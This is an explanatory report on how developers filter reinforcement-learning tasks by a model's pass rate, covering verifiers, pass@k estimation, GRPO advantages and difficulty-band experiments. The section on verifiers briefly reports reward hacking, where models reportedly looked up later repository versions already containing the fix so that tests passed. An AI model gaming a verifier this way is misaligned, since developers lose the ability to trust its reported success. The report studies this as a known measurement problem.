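# Training language models only on tasks they can already sometimes solve: effects on learning and on evaluation

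## How tasks are graded and selected when language models are trained by reinforcement learning

Large language models get most of their knowledge from learning to predict text. In a later stage of training, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks whose answers a computer can check, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the kinds of attempt that passed more likely. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to use such training successfully. Training runs have since grown very large. The company Reflection generated over 100 million attempts in four weeks while training its Beam model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

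Before or during a reinforcement learning run, developers commonly measure how often the model already succeeds at each task. They drop the tasks it never solves, and often those it always solves. This selection also affects the figures outsiders use to judge the trained model.

### Tasks, rollouts and verifiers

A task is a problem given to the model together with a way of grading the answer. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, distinguish the task from its environment, which consists of the actions the model can take and the files, programs or simulated websites they affect. A rollout is one complete attempt by the model. The verifier is the program that grades the rollout, or sometimes a second language model that judges it against a marking scheme.

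Lambert gives the example of a simple mathematics task that asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. In a successful rollout, the model lists the primes from 2 to 19, adds them up and writes 77 inside a box, a typesetting convention that lets a short script find the answer. The verifier extracts the number, compares it with the stored solution, and returns 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. It checks only the final number, so a rollout that reached 77 through two errors that cancelled out would also earn a 1.

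Software tasks need a more elaborate setup. In those Barber and Denain describe, the model receives a snapshot of a code repository in which some tests fail, along with a request to repair the bug. It reads files, edits them and runs commands, and then the verifier runs the tests. In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known collection of such tasks, the tests that used to fail must now pass, and the tests that used to pass must still do so. Many different repairs could meet both conditions, and the verifier can check them without a reference solution.

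A verifier can also pass work that it should fail. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned models that look up later versions of the repository, which already contain the fix. Getting a passing grade without doing the task as intended is called reward hacking, and every success rate based on a verifier includes any reward hacking the verifier misses.

This arrangement is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of openly released models, introduced the term. An earlier method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores answers with a reward model, a separate network trained on people's preferences between answers. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Its training set had about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics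 problems and half instructions with constraints that a program could check. Some developers give partial credit, for example in proportion to the number of software tests passed. With all-or-nothing grading, a model's performance on a task can be described by a single number, the probability that it answers correctly.

### Pass rate and pass@k

A language model generates text by random sampling, so two rollouts on the same task usually differ, and one may pass while the other fails. The pass rate, p, is the probability that a single rollout passes. It depends on the task, the model, and settings such as how much randomness the sampling allows and how long an answer may be. Developers can't observe p directly, so they run n rollouts and estimate it with the measured pass rate, c/n, where c is the number that pass.

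Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k rollouts passes. A single rollout fails with probability 1 − p. If the rollouts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which leaves

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model can have a measured pass rate of zero on a task it can sometimes solve. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, show three programming problems on which Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, had pass rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The chance of at least one success in eight attempts is nearly 1 for the easiest problem, 0.77 for the middle one and 0.04 for the hardest. With a hundred attempts, it is nearly 1 for the middle problem and 0.39 for the hardest. Someone who tried the hardest problem only eight times would see no successes about 96% of the time, and might conclude that Codex could not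 solve it.

Estimating pass@k takes some care. It is tempting to put the measured pass rate into the formula, but Chen and colleagues show that the result is biased. Their alternative is to take n rollouts, with n at least as large as k, and compute the share of all possible sets of k rollouts that contain at least one success:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Suppose two of eight rollouts pass and the developer wants pass@4. There are 70 ways to pick four rollouts from the eight, and 15 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. Putting 0.25 into the simple formula gives 0.68, which is noticeably too low.

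Researchers usually report pass@k averaged over many tasks, which can hide a difference that matters for training. Suppose one model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another solves every task half the time. Both have an average pass@1 of 50%, but at pass@8 the first still scores 50% and the second scores 99.6%. Training could greatly raise the second model's average pass rate without enabling it to solve any new tasks, whereas the first model can improve only by solving tasks it has never solved.

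### How grades change the model

After grading, the algorithm uses the rewards to update the model's weights. It does this by calculating each rollout's advantage, which measures how much better the rollout did than expected. A positive advantage makes the words of that rollout more likely in future, and a negative advantage makes them less likely. Lambert notes that there is no update when the advantage is zero.

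Algorithms differ in where the expectation comes from. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind Tulu 3, trains an additional network to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without that network. For each task the model produces a group of rollouts, 64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. The advantage of rollout i is

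A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r_i is its reward. Every word of the rollout receives the same advantage, including any mistaken steps in a solution that came out right.

Suppose two of eight rollouts on a task are correct, and each correct rollout gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8) ≈ 0.433. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. This is 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 for each correct rollout and −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58 for each wrong one. The eight advantages add up to zero. The algorithm pushes the model towards each correct rollout three times as strongly as it pushes it away from each wrong one. If the reward for a correct rollout were 10 instead of 1, the advantages would be the same, because the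 mean and standard deviation would also be ten times as large.

Now suppose that all eight rollouts fail. Every reward equals the mean of 0, so every numerator in the formula is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so the formula as written would divide zero by zero. Implementations avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026), a paper on video reasoning, does in its version of the formula. All eight advantages are then exactly zero. They are also zero when all eight rollouts succeed, since every reward again equals the mean. Only a group with both passes and failures produces nonzero advantages, and the case for leaving out the other groups starts from this fact.

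In DeepSeekMath, a group with zero advantages can still change the weights slightly, because the loss also includes a penalty that pulls the model back towards an earlier copy of itself. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used modification of GRPO from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops this penalty. The zeros themselves arise because GRPO compares rollouts within a group. Under PPO, if the additional network had predicted a reward of 0.3 on a task, eight failures would each fall short of the prediction, and the model would receive a negative update.

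### Where selection can take place

A developer can select tasks by pass rate once before training, at intervals during training, or within each batch. The timing matters because pass rates change as the model learns. For example, a model might be unable to solve a task just before reinforcement learning begins, but solve it one time in ten after a few hundred updates because of what it learned from other tasks.

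When tasks are selected before training, the developer runs the starting model several times on every task, applies a rule to the measured pass rates and trains on the tasks that remain. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) describes a filter of this kind, which the model's developers chose because selecting during training uses up rollouts while the run is under way. However, the measured pass rates become outdated as the model changes, and the task in the example would stay excluded however capable the model became.

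Selection at intervals uses new measurements each time. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline in which the developers measure the current model's pass rates again between major stages of training and remove tasks that have become too easy. A task removed earlier for being too hard can return only if the developer measures the unfiltered pool (all the tasks before any selection) again, not just the tasks that remain. The ZAYA1 pipeline also has a stage in which a scheduler continuously adjusts task difficulty, so a single run can combine several kinds of selection.

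Selection within each batch uses the training rollouts themselves. DAPO uses batches of 512 tasks, with 16 rollouts per task. The program draws tasks, generates and grades the rollouts, and discards every task whose 16 rollouts all passed or all failed. It then draws more tasks until the batch is full of tasks with both passes and failures. A discarded task stays in the pool and can be drawn again. Once the task in the example had reached a pass rate of 0.1, a group of 16 rollouts would contain at least one success about 81% of the time, and the model would begin to learn from it. The drawback is that the program spends compute on rollouts it then throws away. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) proposes reducing this waste by predicting a task's difficulty from earlier results, without running the model on it again.

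"Filtering" can therefore describe quite different policies. The first uses the starting model's failures to exclude tasks for the whole run. DAPO drops a task from only the current batch when every rollout fails. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that this will still exclude hard tasks repeatedly, because a fixed number of rollouts seldom includes a success when the pass rate is low.

Removing tasks also differs from reordering them. *SPEED-RL* (2025) describes curriculum learning as arranging training examples by increasing difficulty. Some developers sort the tasks once, in advance, by pass rate or human ratings. The hard tasks stay in the collection but come later, when the model may be ready for them. Other methods are more likely to select tasks of medium difficulty, so hard tasks become rare but are not excluded. If a training run ends before it reaches the hardest tasks in a curriculum,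 however, the effect on the model is the same as if the developer had removed them.

Training a model on a selected set of tasks raises three questions. The first is whether practice on tasks it can sometimes solve only makes those successes more reliable, or also teaches it to solve tasks it never could before. The second is how large its improvement appears, since the gain measured on tasks that passed the filter can differ a good deal from the gain on the unfiltered pool. The third is how the model performs on a test whose tasks someone else chose by a different rule, possibly including tasks that nobody could complete.

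## What it means for a task to be feasible

When developers call a training task feasible, or solvable, they can mean any of five things:

- A correct solution exists, given the information, tools and time the model will have.
- The reference solution supplied with the task passes the verifier.
- A person or a strong model has solved the task.
- The starting model, meaning the model as it stands just before reinforcement learning begins, solves the task at least once in k attempts.
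- A model that has read the task predicts that it is solvable.

Whether a solution exists depends on the task and its setup. Developers can rarely prove that one does or doesn't exist, so they use the other four as evidence, and these often conflict.

### How a task can pass one test and fail another

Whether a problem has a solution can depend on the programming language or search tool the model must use. Reflection trained its Beam model partly on programming-contest problems, which require a program to finish within a time limit. Contest organisers often choose the limit with a fast language such as C++ in mind, so a Python program that uses the right algorithm may still run out of time. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the developers generated Python solutions and ruled out Python for any problem where the solution took unusually long. The model could attempt every problem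 in C++ but only 70% of them in Python. Likewise, a person with an ordinary browser may be able to answer a web-search question that the model can't, because the answer is on a page that its search tool does not index or that is behind a CAPTCHA.

Checking a reference solution takes little effort and catches many faults. Each of Reflection's terminal tasks, in which the model types commands into a computer, comes with a script that runs the reference solution. The script had to earn the full reward in all five runs, and a script that did nothing had to earn zero in all five. If a task passes both checks, its environment starts up and its verifier accepts at least one solution. However, whoever wrote the script may have known things that the model will not. For example, a task might ask for a table of results without naming a file format, even though the verifier can read only one. The reference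 solution uses that format and passes, while an equally good table in another format fails. To find this kind of fault in its software tasks, Reflection had a model write an alternative solution that also fitted the description, then checked whether the tests rejected it.

For a mathematics problem, the reference solution is often just the stored answer, and comparing that answer with itself provides very little evidence that it is correct. If the stored answer is 12 and the true answer is 14, the reference passes and every correct rollout fails.

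An independent solve is better evidence that a task is feasible. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a 0% pass rate may be infeasible unless a second annotator has completed a "blind solve", solving it without seeing the solution. An annotator who succeeds had only the information the model will have, so the task description must be adequate. A strong model can also be the independent solver, but its success is weaker evidence if it had better tools or passed by reward hacking. Reflection therefore had a judge model read the successful rollouts on its terminal tasks.

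Whether a task is feasible depends on which model attempts it and when in training. The starting model may fail at tasks that a stronger solver can solve easily, and its abilities change during training. When Beam's training began, the model could reliably solve only about 10% of the contest problems, but by the end it could reliably solve about 70%.

Predictions are the easiest evidence to collect because nobody has to run the task. For its software tasks, Reflection asked a model whether the description contained everything the tests required, and withheld the reference solution so the reviewing model saw only what the solver would see. It asked three times for each criterion and rejected the task if any valid answer was negative. This strict rule will discard some good tasks and can miss problems that appear only when the task runs, such as a server that never starts.

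### The rules developers use

A feasibility filter removes tasks that a chosen model fails in every one of a fixed number of attempts. If developers also remove tasks with pass rates above an upper limit, the range of pass rates they keep is called a difficulty band. The chosen model may be the starting model or a reference model, which is another model, usually a stronger one, used to judge whether a task is solvable.

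Several of the 18 people whom Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a minimum pass rate of about 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. These rules are not equivalent, since a task with a true pass rate of 0.5% still has a 27% chance of producing a success in 64 attempts. The figures are rules of thumb from anonymous interviews, so they show what practitioners ask for but not which thresholds work best. One interviewee would include some tasks at 0%, alongside others at 5% and 30%, because the 0% tasks become learnable after some training. Interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, which is lost if the developer discards a good one. Keeping a broken task would waste much of the compute used to train on it, which the company Mechanize estimates at about $2,400 per task.

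Reflection cut several million tasks to nearly one million, using different rules for different kinds of task. It discarded a terminal task if a strong model failed all k attempts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* defends this rule as practical, while conceding that repeated failure does not prove a task impossible or badly specified. Reflection kept a web-search question if a strong model's success rate was at least 12.5 percentage points higher than a weak model's, or if the weak model never solved it. Taken literally, this rule keeps a question that both models always fail, which the terminal rule would remove. Web-search questions also had to pass other checks, including that the search tool could reach the necessary pages and that the stored answer was valid.

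The comparison of a weak and a strong model follows Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, who built a training set called Guru that covers mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. They ran a 7-billion-parameter model and a stronger 30-billion-parameter model 16 times each on every task, and removed tasks in three cases:

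- The weak model succeeded at least 15 times, so the task was too easy.
- The strong model never succeeded, which they took as a sign of an ambiguous question, a wrong answer key, or a task unsuited to this training, such as one that needs extreme numerical precision or an external tool.
- The weak model succeeded more often than the strong one. When they examined such tasks, the stored answer was often wrong. They suspected that the weak model had memorised the same wrong answer from its earlier training data.

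This filter, together with stricter rules for mathematics and science, reduced 209,600 tasks to 91,900. The filter removed 24% of the code tasks and 89% of the science questions. For science, Cheng and colleagues required the strong model's pass rate to be at least 0.5 higher than the weak model's, because both the questions and the verifier were less reliable. This rule would have removed a science question that both models solved a quarter of the time, even though both could sometimes solve it.

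Some later developers began with Guru and applied their own filters. For *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning*, Motif Technologies took the Guru code tasks that a stronger model, with 30 billion parameters, had solved in one to ten of 16 attempts. It then ran the starting model five times on each of these tasks and kept those with at least one success and at least one failure. From a separate set of instruction-following tasks, it kept only those with one or two successes in five attempts.

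Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, also drew on Guru to train SR²AM, a family of models that decide when to plan ahead. For the first version, they kept tasks that the model solved 1 to 15 times in 16 attempts before reinforcement learning. The second version started from a stronger model, and they narrowed the range to 1 to 6 successes in 8. Because a full rollout with searches is expensive, they filtered web questions by having another language model answer each one 32 times from memory, and kept those it answered correctly less than 30% of the time. This removes questions that are too easy but sets no minimum success rate, so a question whose answer is nowhere on the web would pass. For the first version, 124,596 web questions passed this filter, compared with 110,086 questions of other kinds that passed the 1-to-15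 filter.

Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026) combined prediction with attempts by a strong model to filter TMax, a collection of computer-generated terminal tasks. *Tmax* (2026) reports 13,565 environments, but their paper, *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, uses a version labelled TMax-15K. Their automated review read each task without running it and found at least one of eight kinds of fault in more than 60% of the tasks. They then gave GPT-5.4 two attempts at each remaining task and removed those it failed both times, which left about 3,500.

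The 60% figure does not mean that most of TMax was infeasible, because one of the faults, a weak verifier, makes a task too easy to pass. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that the review may flag good tasks and miss bad ones. They describe the tasks GPT-5.4 failed as either excessively difficult or incompatible with their training infrastructure, so the second step did not separate hard tasks from broken ones.

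What repeated failure says about a task depends on which model attempted it. The task may just be hard if a small starting model keeps failing, but it is more likely to be faulty if a model far stronger than the one in training also keeps failing. A task that only the stronger model can solve, though, may give the starting model no successful rollouts to learn from, at least early in training. Sometimes the model used to measure difficulty is weaker than the one in training. *P1-VL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters to solve physics-olympiad problems with diagrams, and rated difficulty for both using 72 attempts per problem by a 30-billion-parameter model. A problem that this model never solved could have been within the larger model's reach from the start.

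### How often a few failures mislead

By the pass@k formula, if a model solves a task with probability p = 0.02 per attempt, the probability of no successes is 0.85 in 8 attempts, 0.27 in 64 and 0.08 in 128. A developer who discards every task with no successes in 8 attempts will therefore discard about 85% of these tasks. Reducing that share to below 5% takes 149 attempts per task.

The table applies this calculation to several of the rules above. In each row, p is the pass rate of the model whose attempts the developer counted.

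| Source of the rule | Whose attempts | Number of attempts | Chance of no success if p = 0.02 | Chance of no success if p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* | Starting model | 5 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| Deng and colleagues, second version | Starting model | 8 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Deng and colleagues, first version | Starting model | 16 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
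| Cheng and colleagues | Stronger reference model | 16 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| Interviewees of Barber and Denain | Model in training | 64 or 128 | 0.27 or 0.08 | Below 0.01 |
| Luo and colleagues | 30-billion-parameter model | 72 | 0.23 | Below 0.01 |

Tests with the fewest attempts also exclude tasks of moderate difficulty. A terminal task that GPT-5.4 solves half the time has a one-in-four chance of failing a two-attempt test. A test that gives the starting model five attempts excludes a third of the tasks it solves one time in five, even though most groups of eight or more rollouts on those tasks would have included both successes and failures.

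A model can fail every attempt at a task and still have a pass rate above zero. With a pass rate of 31%, it would fail eight times in a row about 5% of the time, so by the usual 95% standard, eight straight failures rule out only pass rates above 31%. The limit falls to about 4.6% after 64 failures and 2.3% after 128. A developer who wants to apply the interviewees' 2–3% minimum therefore needs roughly 128 attempts, the larger of their two numbers.

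More attempts can create the opposite error, where a task counts as feasible although the model cannot solve it. Suppose a verifier wrongly passes 1% of bad rollouts, perhaps because the answer is easy to guess. On a task the model cannot solve, the chance of at least one false pass is 8% in 8 attempts and 72% in 128. A rule that accepts a single success in 128 attempts therefore needs a much more reliable verifier than one that accepts a single success in 8. This is one reason to remove guessable questions before measuring pass rates. Reflection dropped multiple-choice and yes/no questions, along with questions whose answer was a very common value such as 0, 1 or π.

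Rules that compare two models have a similar weakness. If a weak and a strong model each have a 50% chance of solving a task on any attempt, and each makes 16 attempts, the weak one will score higher about 43% of the time by chance. The rule of Cheng and colleagues would remove the task as suspect even though its answer key was correct. The risk is small when the strong model is clearly better at the task.

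Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, studied how much labels of problem difficulty change when researchers repeat the measurement. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, on 1,023 problems from the MATH collection, and labelled a problem hard if its measured pass rate was at most 0.1. They compared two sets of labels by dividing the number of problems labelled hard both times by the number labelled hard at least once, so identical sets score 1.

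Chakma and colleagues first estimated how the true pass rates were spread across the problems, then used this to predict the agreement for any number of rollouts. The predicted agreement was 0.63 with 8 rollouts per problem, 0.73 with 16, and 0.88 with 128. If the two sets are the same size, an agreement of 0.63 means that about 23% of the problems in each set are missing from the other. They projected that reaching 0.90 would take 242 rollouts per problem and reaching 0.95 would take 2,111. To test the method, they fixed their predictions for 40 and 64 rollouts before generating the data. The measured agreement was 0.85 and 0.87, slightly higher than the predicted 0.81 and 0.84 but within the ranges they had stated.

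Most of this instability came from random sampling. Agreement was 0.80 between two measurements of the same unchanged model, each with 32 rollouts per problem, and 0.75 between models from separate training runs. Pooling 128 rollouts into one estimate gave an agreement of 0.88, while splitting the same number into four blocks of 32 and calling a problem hard only if it was hard in all four gave 0.79. A developer who can repeat measurements should therefore pool the results before applying the threshold.

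The label "never solved" was unreliable too. The model earned no reward on 218 of the hard problems in at least one of five training runs. In a later evaluation with 128 rollouts per problem, it solved 116 of them at least once.

These exact figures apply to one small model, one set of problems and a threshold of 0.1. The number of rollouts needed depends on how many tasks have pass rates near the threshold, so a pool of mostly very easy and impossible tasks would give more stable labels. Unstable labels may do less harm to training than to claims about individual tasks. Chakma and colleagues compared two selections that removed 5% and 28% of the usable training signal. The resulting models' scores on held-out problems differed by less than one percentage point, although the experiment could not reliably detect differences that small.

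### What the never-solved group contains

Tasks with no successes can be broken or merely hard, and the proportions depend on the number of attempts. Suppose a pool includes 100 broken tasks, which no rollout can pass, and 100 hard tasks with a pass rate of 0.02. After 8 attempts at each task, all the broken tasks and about 85 of the hard ones remain unsolved, so discarding the unsolved tasks would remove nearly as many good tasks as broken ones. After 128 attempts, only about 8 of the hard tasks remain unsolved, so discarding would remove mostly broken ones.

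The extra attempts need not add much computation across the whole pool. Deng and colleagues point out that a developer checking whether a model can ever solve a task can stop after the first success. Easy tasks need one or two attempts, and only those that look impossible use the full allowance.

Some tasks stay in the group because the answer key is wrong. Others have a correct answer key, but the description omits something the solver needs, such as a figure, an earlier part of the question or an assumption. If nobody could solve the problem without the missing information, the task is impossible. In software and terminal tasks, the environment may be at fault. Reflection found faults in the terminal tasks it generated, including sandboxes (the isolated computers in which the model works) with too few resources and verifiers that ran out of time.

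The grader can also reject correct answers. Reflection began with an existing program for checking mathematical answers and found that it mishandled some ordinary notation, including plain-text square roots and European-style intervals. A model that always wrote its answers in one of these forms could solve a problem every time and still have a measured pass rate of zero. Errors in prompt formatting can also make a capable model look weak on every task they affect.

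Length limits also cause apparent failures. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and developers cap the number of tokens in a rollout. A rollout that reaches the cap before giving an answer counts as a failure. Chakma and colleagues tested the effect of the cap by raising it from 1,024 to 5,120 tokens. The share of rollouts cut short fell from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the set of hard problems changed no more than it did when they repeated the measurement at the same cap, so the cap had little effect on which problems counted as hard in their study. It may matter more for models that write much longer solutions, since a few thousand tokens would cover only the beginning of their reasoning.

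The pattern of failures can help separate these causes. For the science questions that Reflection adapted from online forums, a model solved each question several times and the judge used in training graded the attempts. A final check then covered the question, the stored answer and the attempts together. If several attempts agreed with each other but not with the stored answer, the stored answer was probably wrong. If a rejected attempt was correct under another reasonable reading of the question, the question was ambiguous. If the judge gave different grades to equivalent answers, the grading was unreliable. When none of these applied, difficulty was the most likely explanation. The method can still go wrong when a hard question has a tempting wrong answer, because a model may give that answer repeatedly and make the stored answer look wrong.

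Luo and colleagues tried to repair the physics problems that were never solved in 72 attempts. They had already cut their collection from 13,432 problems to 8,033 by removing items with unverifiable answers, missing figures and other defects, but they still treated the unsolved problems as a mixture of very hard questions and malformed ones. They used a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, to check whether each question matched its image and included all the physical conditions and numerical values needed for a solution, and to rewrite ambiguous descriptions. They dropped the problems it could not repair and kept the others for training.

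Some of these problems may have needed no repair. Luo and colleagues measured pass rates using only a rule-based program to compare answers. Physics answers are often formulas that can be written in several equivalent forms, and they had designed a second verifier, based on a language model, to catch correct answers that the rules missed. They did not use it when measuring difficulty, so a problem could have had a pass rate of zero even though the model had given a correct formula in an unexpected form. The repairs also relied on a model to judge that the revised question was complete, and this prediction of feasibility can be wrong.

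Their first two training stages used only problems with a pass rate above zero, but the third brought back those with a pass rate of zero. By then the developers had raised the smaller model's token limit from 40,000 to 80,000. For the larger model, they raised the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 16. The longer limit could let the smaller model finish solutions that had been cut off, and the extra rollouts gave the larger model more chances to solve each problem.

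## Why tasks that are always failed or always solved are removed

GRPO gives every rollout in a group an advantage of zero when they all pass or all fail, so training on tasks the model always fails or always solves uses compute but teaches the model nothing. Many developers also argue that the model should learn the most for a given amount of compute from tasks it solves half the time, because rewards vary most on those tasks.

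GRPO's formula alone does not justify this preference for a pass rate of one half, and experiments that compare tasks of different difficulty have had conflicting results on it.

### The chance of a mixed group

A mixed group contains at least one success and at least one failure. If the model solves a task with probability p, all G rollouts in a group succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. What remains is the chance of a mixed group:

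1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Pass rate p | Chance of a mixed group, G = 8 | Chance of a mixed group, G = 16 | Reward variance p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.010 |
| 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.020 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.048 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.090 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.160 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | Above 0.99 | 0.210 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | Above 0.99 | 0.250 |

The results are the same for p and 1 − p, so the row for 0.1 also covers a pass rate of 0.9.

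At a pass rate of 0.02, a developer using groups of eight generates about 54 rollouts for every mixed group, compared with just over eight at a pass rate of 0.5. Larger groups do not reduce the number of rollouts needed for tasks with such low pass rates. A group of 16 is more likely to be mixed, but the developer generates about 58 rollouts for every mixed group.

The table gives a good reason to avoid tasks with pass rates near 0 or 1, but little reason to aim for exactly one half, because with 16 rollouts, any task with a pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8 produces a mixed group of successes and failures at least 97% of the time.

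### Reward variance and its link to learning

The case for choosing tasks the model solves half the time depends on the variance of the reward, shown in the last column. Twice the variance is the chance that two rollouts on the same task give the model one success and one failure to compare. The variance is zero when p is 0 or 1 and highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5.

GRPO weakens the link between variance and the size of an update because it divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. If a share m of the G rollouts in a group succeed, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 2G√(m(1 − m)). For eight rollouts, the total is 8 when four succeed and 5.3 when only one does, so a group with a single success has about two thirds of the maximum weight, compared with 44% without the division.

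*Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gives a more formal argument for training on tasks of intermediate difficulty. The argument applies to training that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, where β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single task with rewards of 0 and 1, the known best solution multiplies the starting model's probability of each correct answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to one.

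They then ask how far the starting model is from this optimum. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They state the following lower bound:

divergence ≥ p(1 − p) / (2β²).

The right-hand side is largest at p = 0.5. At p = 0 or p = 1, the divergence is exactly zero because the objective favors no answer over another. Bae and colleagues use the divergence to measure how much the model can learn from the task.

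Although they state the bound for every positive β, their proof assumes that 1/β is much smaller than 1, which means a strong penalty, and drops the smaller terms. Their derivation also gives the exact divergence:

ln(1 − p + p·e^(1/β)) − p/β.

At β = 1 and p = 0.5, the divergence equals 0.120, slightly less than the supposed minimum of 0.125. At β = 0.1 it equals 4.3, while the bound is 12.5. The pass rate with the largest divergence also falls as the penalty weakens, from nearly 0.5 under a strong penalty to 0.42 at β = 1 and 0.10 at β = 0.1. With a weak penalty, the optimal model would answer correctly almost every time, so a model that seldom succeeds would have to change the most. The same theory then favours hard tasks. The theory does not cover DAPO, which has no penalty.

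Even where the bound holds, it describes only one task at one moment. A model can be far from the optimum on a task and still improve little after a few updates, or improve on that task without getting better at others. Training also tends to raise pass rates, so a task with a pass rate of 0.02 tends to become more useful during a run and one at 0.98 less useful, even though both start with the same variance.

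### Testing difficulty bands during training

Bae and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model they had first trained on 1,107 worked solutions to mathematics problems. Each update used 16 problems, with 16 rollouts per problem. If a problem's measured pass rate fell outside the chosen difficulty band, they discarded it and drew another until the batch was full. They trained for 256 updates and averaged the model's scores on five mathematics tests.

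| Problems kept, by measured pass rate | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| Above 0 | 24.9 |
| Below 1 | 24.2 |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |

The model scored 20.2% before reinforcement learning. Removing both kinds of uniform group raised the score one point above that of ordinary GRPO, and narrowing the band to 0.3–0.7 raised it by almost three more. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.6% with no filter, 39.9% with uniform groups removed and 41.8% with the 0.3–0.7 band.

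Small differences in this table are weak evidence because Bae and colleagues report one score per setting and some of the tests are short. AIME, a competition for strong school students, has only 30 problems, so solving one more raises the five-test average by 0.67 points. The 0.1–0.9 band beat the unfiltered run by 2.1 points, and three extra AIME problems account for 2.0 of them. The 0.3–0.7 band's lead is more reliable because it scored higher on four of the five tests.

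The variance argument does not explain why removing only the failed groups, or only the solved ones, gave lower scores than removing neither. Bae and colleagues suggest that training works best when it balances rewarding good attempts with penalising bad ones. Chance may also have contributed.

Measuring pass rates during training seems to have mattered. When Bae and colleagues applied the 0.2–0.8 band once, using the starting model's pass rates, the average score was 26.3%, the same as with no filter. Using a stronger model's pass rates raised it to 28.4%, and applying the band throughout training raised it to 29.8%.

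All the runs used the same batch size and number of updates, but the filtered runs generated more rollouts. The run with the narrowest band, 0.4–0.6, passed ordinary GRPO's best validation score in less than half as many updates as GRPO took to reach it, but training took longer overall because it rejected so many problems. With 16 rollouts, a problem falls in that band only if the model solves it seven, eight or nine times, and a problem with a true pass rate of 0.5 misses the band 45% of the time. The 0.3–0.7 band would reject the same problem only 8% of the time.

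### When uniform groups still change the model

Advantages are all zero only when every answer in a group gets the same reward, and answers that are equally correct can get different rewards. Bae and colleagues rewarded the model for proper formatting and for not mixing languages, as well as for correctness. A group of 16 wrong answers could still produce an update that improved the formatting. Partial credit has a similar effect, because two failed software repairs may pass different numbers of tests.

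Reinforce, an older and simpler method than GRPO, weights each rollout by its reward without subtracting the group's average. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers −1. With these rewards, if all the answers to a problem are wrong, Reinforce makes each of them less likely, but none of them shows the model what to write instead. For a task the model can never solve, these changes cancel out on average, because lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others. A real batch has too few rollouts for them to cancel exactly, so random changes to the model remain.

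Xiong and colleagues found that such groups can considerably harm training. They compared several algorithms on mathematics problems, tuning each algorithm's settings and generating four answers per problem. Their variant, Reinforce-Rej, drops every group whose answers are all wrong or all correct.

| Algorithm | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.2-3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
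| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Reinforce matched GRPO once it dropped groups of answers that were all right or all wrong. Xiong and colleagues also tested components separately and concluded that GRPO's advantage came mostly from ignoring the all-wrong groups, and that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards made little difference.

Under GRPO, an all-wrong group wastes compute, but under this form of Reinforce it can make the model worse. Many of these harmful groups must have come from problems the model could sometimes solve, since a problem with a pass rate of 0.2 gets all four answers wrong 41% of the time. The result therefore doesn't mean that the problems themselves were useless, and Reinforce-Rej drops the group but leaves the problem in the pool. PPO and some newer methods can learn from all-wrong groups.

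### What it costs to discard rollouts

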